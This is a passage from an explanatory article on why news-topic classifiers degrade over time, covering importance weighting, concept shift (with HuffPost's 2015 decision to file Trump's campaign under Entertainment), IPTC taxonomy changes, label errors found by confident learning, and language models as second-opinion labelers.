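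Suppose a classifier can use only one word, "court". Of every 100 old headlines with the word, 80 are about tennis or basketball and belong in Sports, and 20 are about judges and belong in Politics. In the new period, the split is 30 to 70. Without weights, the classifier learns to answer Sports, which is right for 30% of the new headlines. With weights of 30/80 = 0.375 and 70/20 = 3.5, the old headlines count as 30 for Sports and 70 for Politics, so it learns to answer Politics and is right 70% of the time. A classifier that also uses words like "judge" and "serve" can get both kinds right without weights.

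Later work has mostly confirmed this division. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that no algorithm has a better worst-case error rate than unweighted training on a large set of problems in which the model can represent the truth. The error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of old examples, but the constant is larger when predictions in the new period depend on features about which the old data contain little information. The paper also proves that weighted training is the best choice in certain worst cases where the model cannot represent the truth.

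Shimodaira's condition still matters for flexible models. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, a method that ranges from straight-line models to very flexible ones. If the model can represent the true relationship, training finds that relationship with any reasonable weights. If it can't, unweighted training finds the best approximation for the old period, and importance-weighted training finds the best one for the new period. More flexibility brings a model closer to the case where weights make no difference.

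Neural networks seem to be close to that case. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment in which Byrd and Lipton gave the classes different weights. The weights affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. A simple word-count classifier that sorts headlines into 42 sections is surely misspecified, because it ignores word order and irony, so weighting could help it. For a large neural classifier, the weights may be more useful for estimating the error than for training.

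### The cost of uneven weights

Weighting discards information. Suppose there are 100 labelled sports articles, 90 ordinary ones with weight 0.5 and 10 Olympic ones with weight 5.5. The ten Olympic articles carry 55 of the total weight of 100, so any estimate depends heavily on which ten they happen to be.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of equally weighted articles. If the losses on individual articles are independent and vary equally, with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)². An ordinary average of n articles has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

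n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the sum of the squared weights is 90 × 0.25 + 10 × 30.25 = 325, so n_eff = 10,000/325, or about 31. The 100 labelled articles give roughly as much information about the new period as 31 articles drawn from it.

Shimodaira also proposed a compromise in which each weight is raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the weights are unchanged, and with λ = 0 all articles count equally. With λ = ½ the weights in the example become 0.71 and 2.35, and the effective sample size rises from 31 to 76. The estimate is steadier, but it is biased towards the old period because Olympic stories now carry only 27% of the total weight, although they make up 55% of sports stories during the Games. In Shimodaira's analysis, the best λ for samples of moderate size lies between 0 and 1. Capping the largest weights has a similar effect, and Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that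 a well-chosen cap can make the model improve faster as data is added than the exact weights would.

### Texts with no old counterpart

No choice of power or cap helps if the old period has no examples resembling the new texts. The derivation divides by p(x), so it requires that every text possible in the new period was also possible in the old one. Hardly any headline appears twice, so in practice the condition applies to the words and themes in headlines.

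The Corona headline meets this condition only in part. Old headlines about flu wards can receive high weights, which strengthens the link between intensive care and health. If beer stories have become relatively rare, old headlines about Corona beer receive low weights, which weakens the misleading link between "Corona" and food and drink. But reweighting cannot supply a health story with the word "Corona", because the old data contain none.

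An invented headline such as "Omicron Reaches Texas" is a harder case, because nothing in it apart from the unknown name points to health, and an editor from 2015 could not have filed it with any confidence. There is no old P(Y|X) for such a text, so it makes little sense to ask whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) makes the general point that one can compare how labels depend on inputs only for inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. Its method for splitting a loss of accuracy into parts starts by finding these inputs with a domain classifier. They are the examples that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either period.

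Cai and colleagues suggest reweighting the old data when familiar but difficult stories have become more common, and collecting and labelling new examples when the model fails on kinds that are rare or absent in the old data. For news, labelling could sensibly start with the headlines that the domain classifier confidently identifies as new.

Another option is to label the articles the classifier is least certain about. Kumar and colleagues compared this and other selection strategies with random choice in 144 settings, built from newsgroup posts, Reuters stories and network intrusion records. They simulated both shifting subclasses and changing labels, and allowed 10 or 100 new labels per period. The best selection strategy was at least as good as random choice in 99% of the settings and significantly better in about half, though its advantage was smaller when the drift was larger. Choosing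 uncertain cases often worked best. Selecting by uncertainty may still miss the Corona headline, because a classifier that has seen the word only in beer stories can be confidently wrong.

### Which classifiers age fastest

The alternative to new labels is outside knowledge, which today usually comes from a pretrained encoder. This is a neural network, already trained on a large body of text, that turns each new text into a list of numbers. If that training text covered omicron, the encoder may give the headline numbers similar to those for stories about other viruses, even though no labelled headline mentions omicron. Training for the new task leaves a frozen encoder unchanged and adjusts only a small classifier that uses its output.

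Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how quickly different kinds of models age, including frozen encoders. They used American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025. None of these datasets consists of news articles. They split each dataset into periods, trained a model on all data through period i, and tested it on every period j. The scores form a temporal drift matrix, with a row for each training cutoff i and a column for each test period j. Diagonal entries are scores on the latest period in the training data, and entries with j > i are scores on future periods. The model's decay is the average of the diagonal entries minus the average of the future entries. For error measures, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed.

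On the portraits, where the task was to tell male from female students, the most accurate models lost the most accuracy over time. The best convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns in an image, fell from about 93% on their own period to 79% on later ones. The smallest basic network fell only from 69% to 62%, and the frozen encoders lost 8 to 10 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features each model uses, because those that best separate the classes within one period, such as details of the face, are also the most specific to that period and the first to stop working.

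The same is probably true of names in news. "Biles" is a stronger sign of Sports than "medal" is, but "medal" will still indicate Sports long after Biles has retired.

The Amazon task was to predict a review's star rating, scored by squared error. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had the lowest error on reviews from their own period, 0.68 at best, but it rose by up to 0.13 on later reviews. The error of frozen encoders rose less, by only 0.04 for the steadiest one. But it started between 0.81 and 1.02, so even the best encoder must have averaged about 0.85 or more over the later years tested, while the recurrent networks whose error rose most averaged 0.82.

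Sorting arXiv papers into seven subjects is the task closest to news classification, and frozen encoders were no steadier on it than the other models. On a measure of how well they rank papers for each subject, nearly all the models scored between 97% and 98% on papers from the period they were trained on, and lost about 3 points on later papers. Two frozen encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost the most, at 6.5 and 7.3 points, although DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on the Amazon reviews. A frozen encoder therefore does not reliably protect against new vocabulary, even in topic classification.

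The text comparison is also narrower than it looks, because even the models that were not frozen encoders used word representations from one, RoBERTa. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the arXiv scores held up because RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary of the later papers. RoBERTa dates from 2019, later than much of the test data for a model trained on papers up to 2010. RoBERTa would not have given a news classifier the same advantage on the Corona headline.

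## Third explanation: the labelling rule changed

The third explanation is concept shift, in which the labelling rule changes. A classifier can then become less accurate even if the news stays the same, because it still gives what used to be the right answer. Webb and colleagues give the example of a change in tax law, after which some taxpayers who used to comply no longer do, although they behave as before.

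Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, call a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift and a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift. In their example, someone looking for a home reads property news, where articles about ordinary houses are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. A new editor may change the writing style, or a crisis may bring more articles about ordinary houses, but the same kind of article stays relevant. Once the reader has bought a house and starts planning a holiday, the articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about ordinary houses do not, although the articles themselves haven't changed. Label shift also changed the best guess for the Jim Carrey headline, so Gama and colleagues' claim that only this last change makes the old model obsolete is slightly too strong.

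Concept shift lowers accuracy most for classifiers that learned the old rule well. Suppose there are two topics and the rule reverses for a share a of the articles. If the classifier was right about a share r of those articles, it is now right about 1 − r of them, so its overall accuracy falls by a × (2r − 1). With a = 5% and r = 90%, it loses four percentage points. A classifier that had learned the old rule perfectly would lose five, and one that had been guessing at random (r = 50%) would lose none.

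### Donald Trump as entertainment

HuffPost, then called The Huffington Post, provides the clearest example from news. On 17 July 2015, a month after Donald Trump entered the presidential race, Washington bureau chief Ryan Grim and editorial director Danny Shea announced that they would cover his campaign in the Entertainment section instead of Politics because it was "a sideshow". WTKR's *‘Trump’s campaign is a sideshow’ and will be covered as entertainment* (2015) reports that Grim added a distinction in a separate statement. HuffPost would treat Trump's effect on the Republican Party and the immigration debate as a serious subject, but anything Trump said would go to Entertainment.

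Grim gave the journalism blog PressThink a fuller reason in *Huffington Post says it will frame Trump’s campaign as entertainment* (2015). Grim argued that early polls mostly measure name recognition, so heavy coverage had pushed Trump up in the polls, and the media then used the polls to justify more coverage. HuffPost wanted to show that editors could choose otherwise. Ten days after the announcement, Grim told Poynter (2015), a journalism institute, that the editors would not revisit the decision if Trump did well in early polls or even in a primary.

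The policy lasted less than five months. On 7 December 2015, Trump called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. Hours later, as Poynter (2015) reported, HuffPost's editor-in-chief, Arianna Huffington, announced that the site would stop covering his campaign in Entertainment because it had become "an ugly and dangerous force in American politics". Huffington did not name the new section in her note, but Mediaite's *HuffPo Removes Trump Coverage From Entertainment Section* reported that it was Politics.

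Take an invented headline, "Trump Rules Out Third-Party Run", and a classifier trained on HuffPost headlines from before 17 July 2015. The old rule is the one in force when those training headlines appeared. If HuffPost follows its announcements to the letter, the four answers are:

| Published | Prediction | Topic under the old rule | Topic under the current rule | Recorded label | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
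| Before 17 July 2015 | Politics | Politics | Politics | Politics | No error |
| 17 July to 7 December 2015 | Politics | Politics | Entertainment | Entertainment | The rule moved |
| After 7 December 2015 | Politics | Politics | Politics | Politics | No error |

The unchanged classifier predicts the same label throughout, so it is right until the labelling rule changes, wrong while the new rule applies, and right again after the December reversal. If HuffPost had retrained it in the autumn on recent headlines alone, it would have learned to predict Entertainment and been wrong after the reversal.

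The announcements give the dates of the change and the reasons for it, but they don't show how consistently HuffPost filed its stories. Grim, who had already called the distinction symbolic, told PressThink two days after the first announcement that the staff had still been "ironing out kinks". GantNews later wrote that HuffPost had put "most" of its campaign coverage in Entertainment. Some stories did follow the policy. *HuffPo*, a post on the hostile blog Legal Insurrection, complains that HuffPost ran the news of Trump's decision against a third-party run in Entertainment. Huffington's own column about a Trump rally also appeared there, according to The Hill's *Arianna Huffington*. But two stories are too few to show how HuffPost filed the rest. Grim's finer rule also leaves hard cases, such as a story about Republican senators answering one of Trump's remarks, which concerns both his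 words and their effect on the party.

Learning the new rule improves a classifier's accuracy on these headlines only if editors followed the rule more than half the time. If HuffPost put a share c of them in Entertainment and the rest in Politics, a classifier that always answers Entertainment is right for a share c, and one that always answers Politics is right for 1 − c. At c = 60%, even a fully updated classifier that sees only these headlines would disagree with 40% of the recorded labels.

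### A decision, a new taxonomy or a missing fact

The same text can get a different topic label because editors decide to file it elsewhere, somebody revises the list of topics, or the words now refer to something else.

An editorial decision like HuffPost's has a date and covers a group of articles that can be described, but it can be unclear whether the decision changed a rule or corrected an error. In July, Grim said that HuffPost had "erroneously" been covering Trump as an actual candidate. By that account, the earlier Politics labels were mistakes, not correct applications of an older rule. In the December note, which the forum post *Have you seen this from the Huffington Post* (RallyPoint, 2015) reprints in full, Huffington stood by the July decision and argued that the campaign had changed since. Whether the July decision changed a rule or corrected an error, a classifier that is to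 follow it needs new labels for the old Trump headlines. The distinction does affect whether the classifier's earlier answers were right when it gave them.

A revised taxonomy can change labels at many publishers at once. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a body of news agencies and publishers, maintains Media Topics, a tree of subject codes with 17 top-level branches. IPTC (2023) describes an update that added 9 topics, retired 60 and moved 79 within the tree, and calls it the biggest change to Media Topics so far.

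The politics branch has changed a lot since then. IPTC's *political campaigns* (2009) records that on 26 September 2024 the council retired a code for campaigns for public office, which would have suited many Trump stories. In the same release, IPTC moved "fundamental rights" from politics to society and added topics such as "recall election". In the first quarter of 2025, IPTC (2025) added 8 topics, retired 17 and moved 28. One change split "political parties and movements" into a topic for parties and another for movements and associations. In the second quarter, IPTC (2025) retired "global warming" and told users to choose "climate change" instead. In the second quarter of 2026, IPTC added one topic and retired none because it was still working on a large revision of the sports branch.

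These revisions may not count as concept shift, because IPTC has a policy of never changing what a code means. It keeps retired codes on file, usually with a note on what to use instead. Moving "fundamental rights" to another branch makes no difference to a classifier that predicts the exact code. But if a classifier predicts only the top-level branch, the correct label for every story with that code changes from politics to society, even though the text stays the same. IPTC also does not expect users to adopt each version immediately, so two newsrooms can put the same story in different branches on the same day.

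When categories are moved or merged, a lookup table can convert the old labels, for example by changing every "global warming" to "climate change". A split is harder to repair, because somebody has to read each old story labelled "political parties and movements" to see whether it concerns parties or movements. The same problem arises when HuffPost adds, drops or renames sections.

In the third case, the right label for the same headline changes even though nobody has changed a policy or a list. An invented headline, "Corona Arrives In Texas", would have been about beer in 2015 and about a virus in 2020. The first story belongs in food or business and the second in health, and an editor from either year who read both articles would agree. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes algorithms for situations like this, in which the right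 answer depends on something missing from the classifier's input. For example, "mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. The paper also describes a system for sharing work between computers, whose only input was the lengths of the queues on each machine. Whether a queue of a given length meant that the machine was overloaded depended on the kind of work in it.

The Corona headline is a case of concept shift if the headline is the whole input, because P(Y|X) has changed for that string of words even though the labelling rule has not. Asking editors whether they changed their policy or reading the style guide would therefore not reveal the cause.

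### What counts as the text

Whether a change is concept shift therefore depends on what X includes. If c stands for a piece of context that X leaves out, then

P(Y|x) = Σ_c P(Y|x, c) × P(c|x)

The left side can change even if P(Y|x, c) stays the same for every c, because some contexts may have become more or less common for the same text.

The invented headline "Trump Fires Back At Critics" might have been about a television star in 2012 and a president in 2017. Suppose that, in both periods, editors put 90% of the stories with this headline about his political career in Politics, and 10% of those about his television career. If one in ten of the stories was about his political career in the old period, the probability of Politics given the headline was 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%. If nine in ten are in the new period, it is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

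For a classifier that sees only the headline, this is concept shift. If the input also includes which career the story is about, it is covariate shift, because the 90% and the 10% hold in both periods. Importance weighting is then possible. If the headline is equally common in both periods, old stories about his political career get a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and old stories about television get 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Without the career information, weighting the old copies of this headline can't help, because they are identical and all get the same weight.

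Adding the publication date as context formally turns even HuffPost's Trump policy into covariate shift, but this is of little practical use. The rule "Trump campaign stories go to Entertainment if their date is between 17 July and 7 December 2015" is the same at all times, and only the dates of incoming articles change. But every new article then has a date outside the range of the old data, so the importance weights do not exist, and headlines from June contain no information about what HuffPost will do in August.

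Context helps more when its values recur. A feature recording whether the Entertainment policy was in force would have taken a new value in July 2015, and HuffPost would have needed new labels to learn its effect. In December the feature would have returned to its earlier value, for which plenty of labelled headlines already existed.

Compressing the text works in the opposite direction. Let z be the features that a classifier extracts from a text. The probability of a topic given z is an average over all the texts that share those features:

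P(Y|z) = Σₓ P(Y|x) × P(x|z)

This average can change when different texts come to share the same features, even if no single text has changed topic. In the example of the classifier that uses only the word "court", the same change is covariate shift when the input is the full headline and concept shift when the input is the single word.

A headline compresses an article and, like the Simone Biles headline, may leave out the detail that decided the section. Someone who works only with headlines should therefore expect to find more apparent concept shift than someone who works with full articles. Gama and colleagues recount that "virtual" drift originally meant this kind of change, which comes from an incomplete representation of the data and not from the world. The Corona headline is virtual drift in that sense, but real drift under Gama and colleagues' own definition.

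To separate a changed rule from a missing fact, it can help to imagine an editor from the old period who has the full article and a current editor's background knowledge. If both editors would choose the same topic, the classifier's input lacks something, but if they would still choose differently, the rule has changed. By this test, the Corona headline is a case of missing information. The July 2015 decision is a rule change, because the campaign was hardly different from the day before. The December reversal is less clear, because HuffPost made it on the same day as Trump's proposal. An editor who thought that sideshows belong in Entertainment might have moved the campaign back to Politics without any new rule, because it no longer looked like a sideshow.

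### Unlearning the old rule

Under concept shift, unlike covariate shift, some old labels are wrong under the new rule. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA algorithms therefore learn only from a window of recent examples. A narrow window contains too few examples to learn from, and a wide one slows the reaction to a change, so FLORA2 adjusts the window size as it runs. It cuts the window by a fifth when its recent accuracy is low and still falling, or when its description of the concept has become too long for the number of examples it covers. FLORA3 also stores its old descriptions and tests them again when there are signs of a change, which would help if a publisher returned to an earlier policy.

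A window works poorly for a change as narrow as HuffPost's, because forgetting everything from before July 2015 would remove the sound labels for travel, sports and every other section along with the outdated Trump labels. Webb and colleagues use the term "drift scope" for the part of the input space in which P(Y|X) changes. When the scope is small and known, it seems better to keep the old headlines and relabel only the affected ones. HuffPost could have relabelled its old headlines about Trump's statements from Politics to Entertainment in July, and changed them back in December. Forgetting makes more sense when nobody has announced what changed. FLORA also needs the correct label soon after each prediction. HuffPost has these labels because its editors file every story, but an outside user of the classifier may not.

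### The section or the subject

Many journalists would have objected that a classifier answering Politics was never wrong. According to Poynter, Dean Baquet, then executive editor of The New York Times, called HuffPost's decision "ridiculous". The Hill's *Huffington Post to cover Trump as entertainment news, not politics* (2015) quotes a tweet by Michael Scherer, who asked to be woken when HuffPost put the New England Patriots, a football team, under Crime. On this view, a story about a presidential candidate is about politics wherever the publisher puts it, and the label Entertainment is false.

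The objection confuses two tasks. One is to predict the section in which HuffPost will publish an article. For that task, HuffPost's choice of section is the correct answer by definition, however odd it looks. The other is to identify what the article is about. The section is usually good evidence of the subject, but Grim and Shea chose Entertainment for another purpose. Grim told Poynter that the label let readers know HuffPost was not taking Trump seriously. It expressed a judgment about the candidate, and the stories were still about the same subject as before.

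The verdict on a classifier depends on which task it has. For the headline about the third-party run, in the autumn of 2015:

| Prediction | If the task is to predict the section | If the task is to identify the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Wrong, because the rule moved | Right, and the recorded label is wrong |
| Entertainment | Right | Wrong |

Retraining on the autumn's labels would improve a classifier that suggests sections to HuffPost's editors, because its suggestions should follow the policy. It would make the classifier worse for measuring how much the site wrote about the campaign, where the labels should not follow the policy. If a researcher counted articles by section, campaign coverage would appear to fall in July, but Poynter found that the policy had not really reduced the amount of Trump coverage.

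So the objection is sound if the task was to predict the subject, but not if it was to predict the section. The evaluator has to settle the task before looking at the disagreements, because otherwise they can defend almost any error by switching tasks.

Labelling articles by subject takes more work, because somebody has to read them. For *MN-DS*, Petukhova and Fachada (2023) built a dataset of 10,917 news articles this way. They drew articles at random from a larger collection, read each one thoroughly and gave it one second-level category from IPTC's Media Topics. Once a category had 100 articles, they discarded any more that belonged to it. These labels do not depend on where a publisher put the story, so a decision like HuffPost's would not affect them. However, the cap makes the topic mix artificial, so it does not reflect how common each subject was in the news. They also had to choose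 one category when a story had two subjects, such as an athlete's mental health.

Classifying stories by subject does not remove concept shift either, because people still decide where one subject ends and another begins. Petukhova and Fachada cite the February 2020 edition of Media Topics, in which "fundamental rights" still belonged to politics. A classifier that learned its top-level branches from that edition would put a story about such rights in politics, which would be wrong under the tree that IPTC released in 2024.

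## Fourth explanation: the recorded label is wrong

The classifier may have chosen the topic that the labelling rule requires, while the dataset records a different one. An annotator may have misread the article or clicked the wrong box, or a program that converts a publisher's section names into topics may have matched a section to the wrong topic. This can happen even when neither the news nor the labelling rule has changed.

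Wrong labels can account for much of a good classifier's apparent error. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, inspected every item in a collection often used to test document classifiers. They judged 11.7% of the labels improper and found that 16.7% of the documents had more than one valid label. These problems explained 35% of a top-performing model's mistakes.

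Wrong labels can explain a recent increase in disagreements, though, only if they have become more common too. If 3% of the labels were wrong in the old period and 3% are wrong in the new one, they lower the classifier's score by about the same amount in both. The share could rise if, say, new annotators took over or the publisher changed its software. Even if the share is steady, a wrong label can still explain any single disagreement, such as the one over the Simone Biles headline.

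### Finding suspect labels

Checking every label by hand is slow. Seven students took about two years to inspect 400,000 documents for *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). Confident learning shortens the search by picking out the labels most likely to be wrong. It needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's probabilities (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, *Confident Learning*, 2019).

The classifier first gives every article a probability for each topic. It must not have been trained on that article's label, because it could have memorised a wrong label and would repeat it. The usual solution is to divide the articles into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has been predicted.

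The second step sets a threshold for each topic, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives the topic across the articles recorded under it:

t_j = average of p(j|x) over all articles x recorded as j

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for Politics and 0.6 for Entertainment, because the classifier tends to assign higher probabilities to politics stories. If an article recorded as Politics has a probability of 0.65 for Entertainment, the method counts it as probable Entertainment, because 0.65 is above the 0.6 threshold. If an article recorded as Entertainment has a probability of 0.7 for Politics, the method does not count it as Politics, because 0.7 is below the 0.9 threshold, even though Politics is its most probable topic. The method assigns an article that passes several thresholds to whichever of those topics has the highest probability, and leaves out an article that passes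 none.

The third step turns these counts into an estimated table of recorded and true topics. Suppose that, of 600 articles recorded as Politics, the method counts 450 as Politics and 50 as Entertainment and leaves out 100. It scales the counts up to the full 600, which gives 540 and 60. Of 400 articles recorded as Entertainment, it counts 285 as Entertainment and 15 as Politics, which become 380 and 20. Dividing by 1,000 gives:

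| | Truly Politics | Truly Entertainment |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as Politics | 54% | 6% |
| Recorded as Entertainment | 2% | 38% |

By this estimate, 8% of the labels are wrong, and entertainment stories recorded as Politics outnumber the reverse by three to one.

The last step is to rank the articles by how suspect their labels are. Each article's score is the probability of its recorded topic minus the highest probability among the other topics, and a lower score means a more suspect label. The article recorded as Politics above scores 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3. By the table's estimate, 8% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, so a person would check the 80 articles with the lowest scores.

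Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. One condition is that the chance of an article being mislabelled depends only on its true topic and not on its text. This is doubtful for news, because an annotator is more likely to mislabel a story about an actor who runs for office than an ordinary campaign story. Another is that articles from a topic receive its label more often than articles from any other topic do. A third allows the classifier's probabilities to be wrong, but not by enough to put them on the wrong side of a threshold. Northcutt and colleagues point out that without some condition on the probabilities, nobody can separate errors in the labels from errors in the model.

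The conditions can fail even on simple data. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that Lipton and colleagues also used, did not match those that people recognised. Confident learning's output is best treated as a list of labels for people to check.

### Error rates in news benchmarks

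In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning in this way on ten well-known datasets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The dataset closest to news is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, each labelled with the group where it was posted. Confident learning flagged 93 of the 7,532 test posts. Five crowd workers then judged whether each flagged post fitted the recorded group, the predicted group, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded group alone, the label counted as an error. By this standard, 82 labels were wrong, or 1.09% of the test set.

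The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked the 7,439 posts that the method did not flag. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, experts checked a sample of unflagged images and judged 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimate for the whole set from 6% to about 20%.

The rate could also be lower, depending on what counts as an error. The workers agreed on the predicted group for only 22 of the 82 posts, or 0.3% of the test set. They chose both groups for 12 posts and neither for 5, and reached no majority on the other 43. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* distinguishes such cases, calling a label "wrong" if another label is correct, "mixed" if two or more fit, and "unknown" if none does. As with HuffPost's sections, the recorded group shows only where the post appeared, while the workers judged what it was about.

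AG News, a popular collection of news stories in four topics, was not among the ten datasets, and there seems to be no comparable figure for it, but *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) offers some evidence. A neural classifier disagreed with 475 of the 7,600 test labels, about 6%, and the paper's method grouped most of these cases. In one group, the classifier assigned 45 business stories to World, perhaps because they named a country. In another, nearly all the labels were Sci/Tech and nearly all the predictions were Business, and the paper treats these stories as mislabelled. But a story about a technology company's earnings could fit either topic, so some of them may belong to both topics rather than be mislabelled.

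### How Reuters coded its stories

Esuli and colleagues tested EM on RCV1, a collection of Reuters stories from 1996 and 1997 whose labels are unusually well documented. No formal specification of the labelling process had survived, so Lewis, Yang and colleagues (2004), in *RCV1*, reconstructed it from company documents and interviews. A story could carry several of 103 topic codes. Reuters required every story to have at least one topic code and one region code, and any story with a specific topic code also needed the broader codes above it.

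A rule-based program coded each story first. If the result lacked a topic or region code, an editor coded the story by hand. All stories then went into a queue, which editors reviewed every six hours. In 1997, the program assigned both kinds of code to 505,720 stories, and editors reviewing the queue changed the codes of 66% of them. An editor had coded the other 312,140 stories by hand, and a second editor changed only 7.5% of those (the paper prints 13.4%, which does not match its counts). Editors seem to have agreed with each other far more than with the program, but they could see which stories a colleague had already edited and may have reviewed those less critically.

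Lewis and colleagues found 2,377 stories that had no topic code or no region code, and 14,786 stories, or 1.8%, that lacked a required broader code. They removed the first group and added 25,402 missing broader codes to the second to produce the corrected version, RCV1-v2. They also replaced four outdated region codes, such as one for East Germany. These repairs fix only errors that break a formal policy, so if an editor coded a merger story as a bankruptcy, the wrong code would still be in RCV1-v2.

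Stories that appear twice give some idea of the remaining errors. Lewis and colleagues found 6,271 pairs with identical headlines and text, and in two thirds of these pairs the copies had different topic codes. No classifier that sees only the text can match the codes of both copies. Lewis and colleagues suspect this figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because some pairs may be the versions before and after an editor's correction. In 1,840 pairs, one copy had all the other's topic codes and at least one more.

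A classifier can leave out a code that the record includes without either being wrong, because some codes are plausible for a story but not necessary. For this reason, when Reuters chose new coding software, it measured how often an expert actively disagreed with the software's codes.

### Disagreement after the news has changed

Confident learning and simpler checks both look for labels that differ from a classifier's predictions, so how well they work depends on the classifier's accuracy. For example, a classifier might pick the true topic 95% of the time, whether or not the recorded label is right. In a set of 1,000 articles on two topics, 30 of them with the wrong label, its predictions would differ on average from 48.5 of the 970 correct labels (5%) and 28.5 of the 30 wrong ones (95%). About 37% of those 77 disputed labels would be wrong.

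Now suppose that the news changes and the classifier's accuracy falls to 70%. It disagrees with 30% of the correct labels, or 291, and with 70% of the wrong ones, or 21. There are now 312 disagreements, and the label is wrong in only about 7% of them. In general, if e is the share of wrong labels and a is the classifier's accuracy, the share of disagreements in which the label is wrong is

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

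With more than two topics, the classifier and the recorded label can both be wrong and still disagree. This raises the two shares to at most 38% and 9%.

Looking only at confident disagreements helps if the classifier's confidence is justified. If 3% of labels are again wrong overall, and the classifier is right in 99% of the cases where it gives a topic a probability of 99%, then the label is wrong in about 75% of the disagreements among those cases. But if the news changes and the classifier is right in only 70% of such cases, the label is wrong in only 7% of the disagreements. For example, if a classifier mistakes the invented headline about Corona patients for a beer story, confident learning could list the correct label, health, as a suspect.

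Deleting the 312 disputed articles would make the accuracy estimate worse. Of these, 291 are labeled correctly, and many of those are probably about the newest subjects. The classifier agrees with the recorded labels on all 688 remaining articles, so its accuracy would appear to be 100%, and the test would no longer show the change in the news.

Training on new articles avoids much of this problem. If the rotation in the first step uses only articles from 2020, the classifier learns from other headlines that "Corona" now goes with health. But it also learns any mistake that most annotators made that year, so it cannot detect that mistake. Pooling articles from before and after a deliberate rule change causes a different error. Among HuffPost's headlines from 2012 to 2015, Trump campaign stories under Entertainment would be a minority among similar stories under Politics, and confident learning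 might well flag them even though editors put them there on purpose.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on mislabelled articles as on the rest. It may be less accurate on them if its training data contained the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet photographs whose labels crowd workers had corrected. The model that matched the original, wrong labels most often ranked 29th on the corrected ones, while a much smaller model moved from last to first. A strong classifier can learn to repeat its annotators' mistakes, and when it does, its prediction matches the wrong label and the error goes uncounted as a disagreement.

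### When a topic becomes rare

Annotators' standards can also change without anyone deciding to change the rule. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues, published in 2018, in which people sorted dots that ranged from mostly blue to mostly purple. Once blue dots became rare, people were more likely to call purplish dots blue. Levari and colleagues call this tendency to widen a category as its examples become rare "prevalence-induced concept change".

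If annotators do the same with topics, label shift would itself produce wrong labels. In a year with little travel news, they might start labeling a picnic story as Travel when they would once have chosen a lifestyle topic. The recorded share of Travel would then fall less than the true share. A classifier that still applied the old standard would correctly predict a different topic for some of these stories.

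Later experiments show that the effect is inconsistent, and that people often do the opposite, missing examples of a rare category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, notes that the direction can depend on whether people get feedback on each answer. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested this with images of skin lesions and a large group of online volunteers. With feedback, the volunteers became less willing to call a lesion diseased when disease was rare. Without feedback, they became slightly more willing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

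None of these experiments involved news topics, so the effect may not occur in topic labelling, and if it does, its direction is uncertain. Crowd workers who get no feedback might apply a rare topic to more articles, while newsroom staff whose colleagues correct them might apply it to fewer.

### Language models as a second opinion

A large language model can relabel thousands of articles at little cost, so it is an obvious way to check whether the classifier or the recorded label is wrong. Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, spent about €230 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 29,000 articles in four languages into IPTC's 17 top-level topics. They tested it on 1,129 articles that a person had also labelled, partly because other researchers had criticised the reliability of existing datasets such as *MN-DS*. The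 model's topic matched the person's for about 72% of the articles. The test set contained roughly equal numbers of articles from each topic, so rare topics counted for more than they do in ordinary news. Kuzman and Ljubešić report that agreement between the model and people was about as high as agreement between people.

*FrenchNews-7* (Sobhy, 2026) found much the same for French news with seven sections. The test used 300 articles whose web addresses did not make the section clear. A person who saw only the text agreed with GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on 80.7% of them and with another person on 84.0%. The other person had seen two language models' labels before choosing, so the 84.0% does not quite measure agreement between two independent people.

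Agreement of 81% is good for annotating articles but low for checking labels that are mostly right. If the person's answer is always correct and 3% of the recorded labels are wrong, then by the formula above, the model would be right in only about 11% of the cases where it disagrees with the recorded label on articles like these. When there are two possible topics and a classifier with 70% accuracy also chooses the one that wasn't recorded, the figure rises to 23%, provided that the model and the classifier make their mistakes independently.

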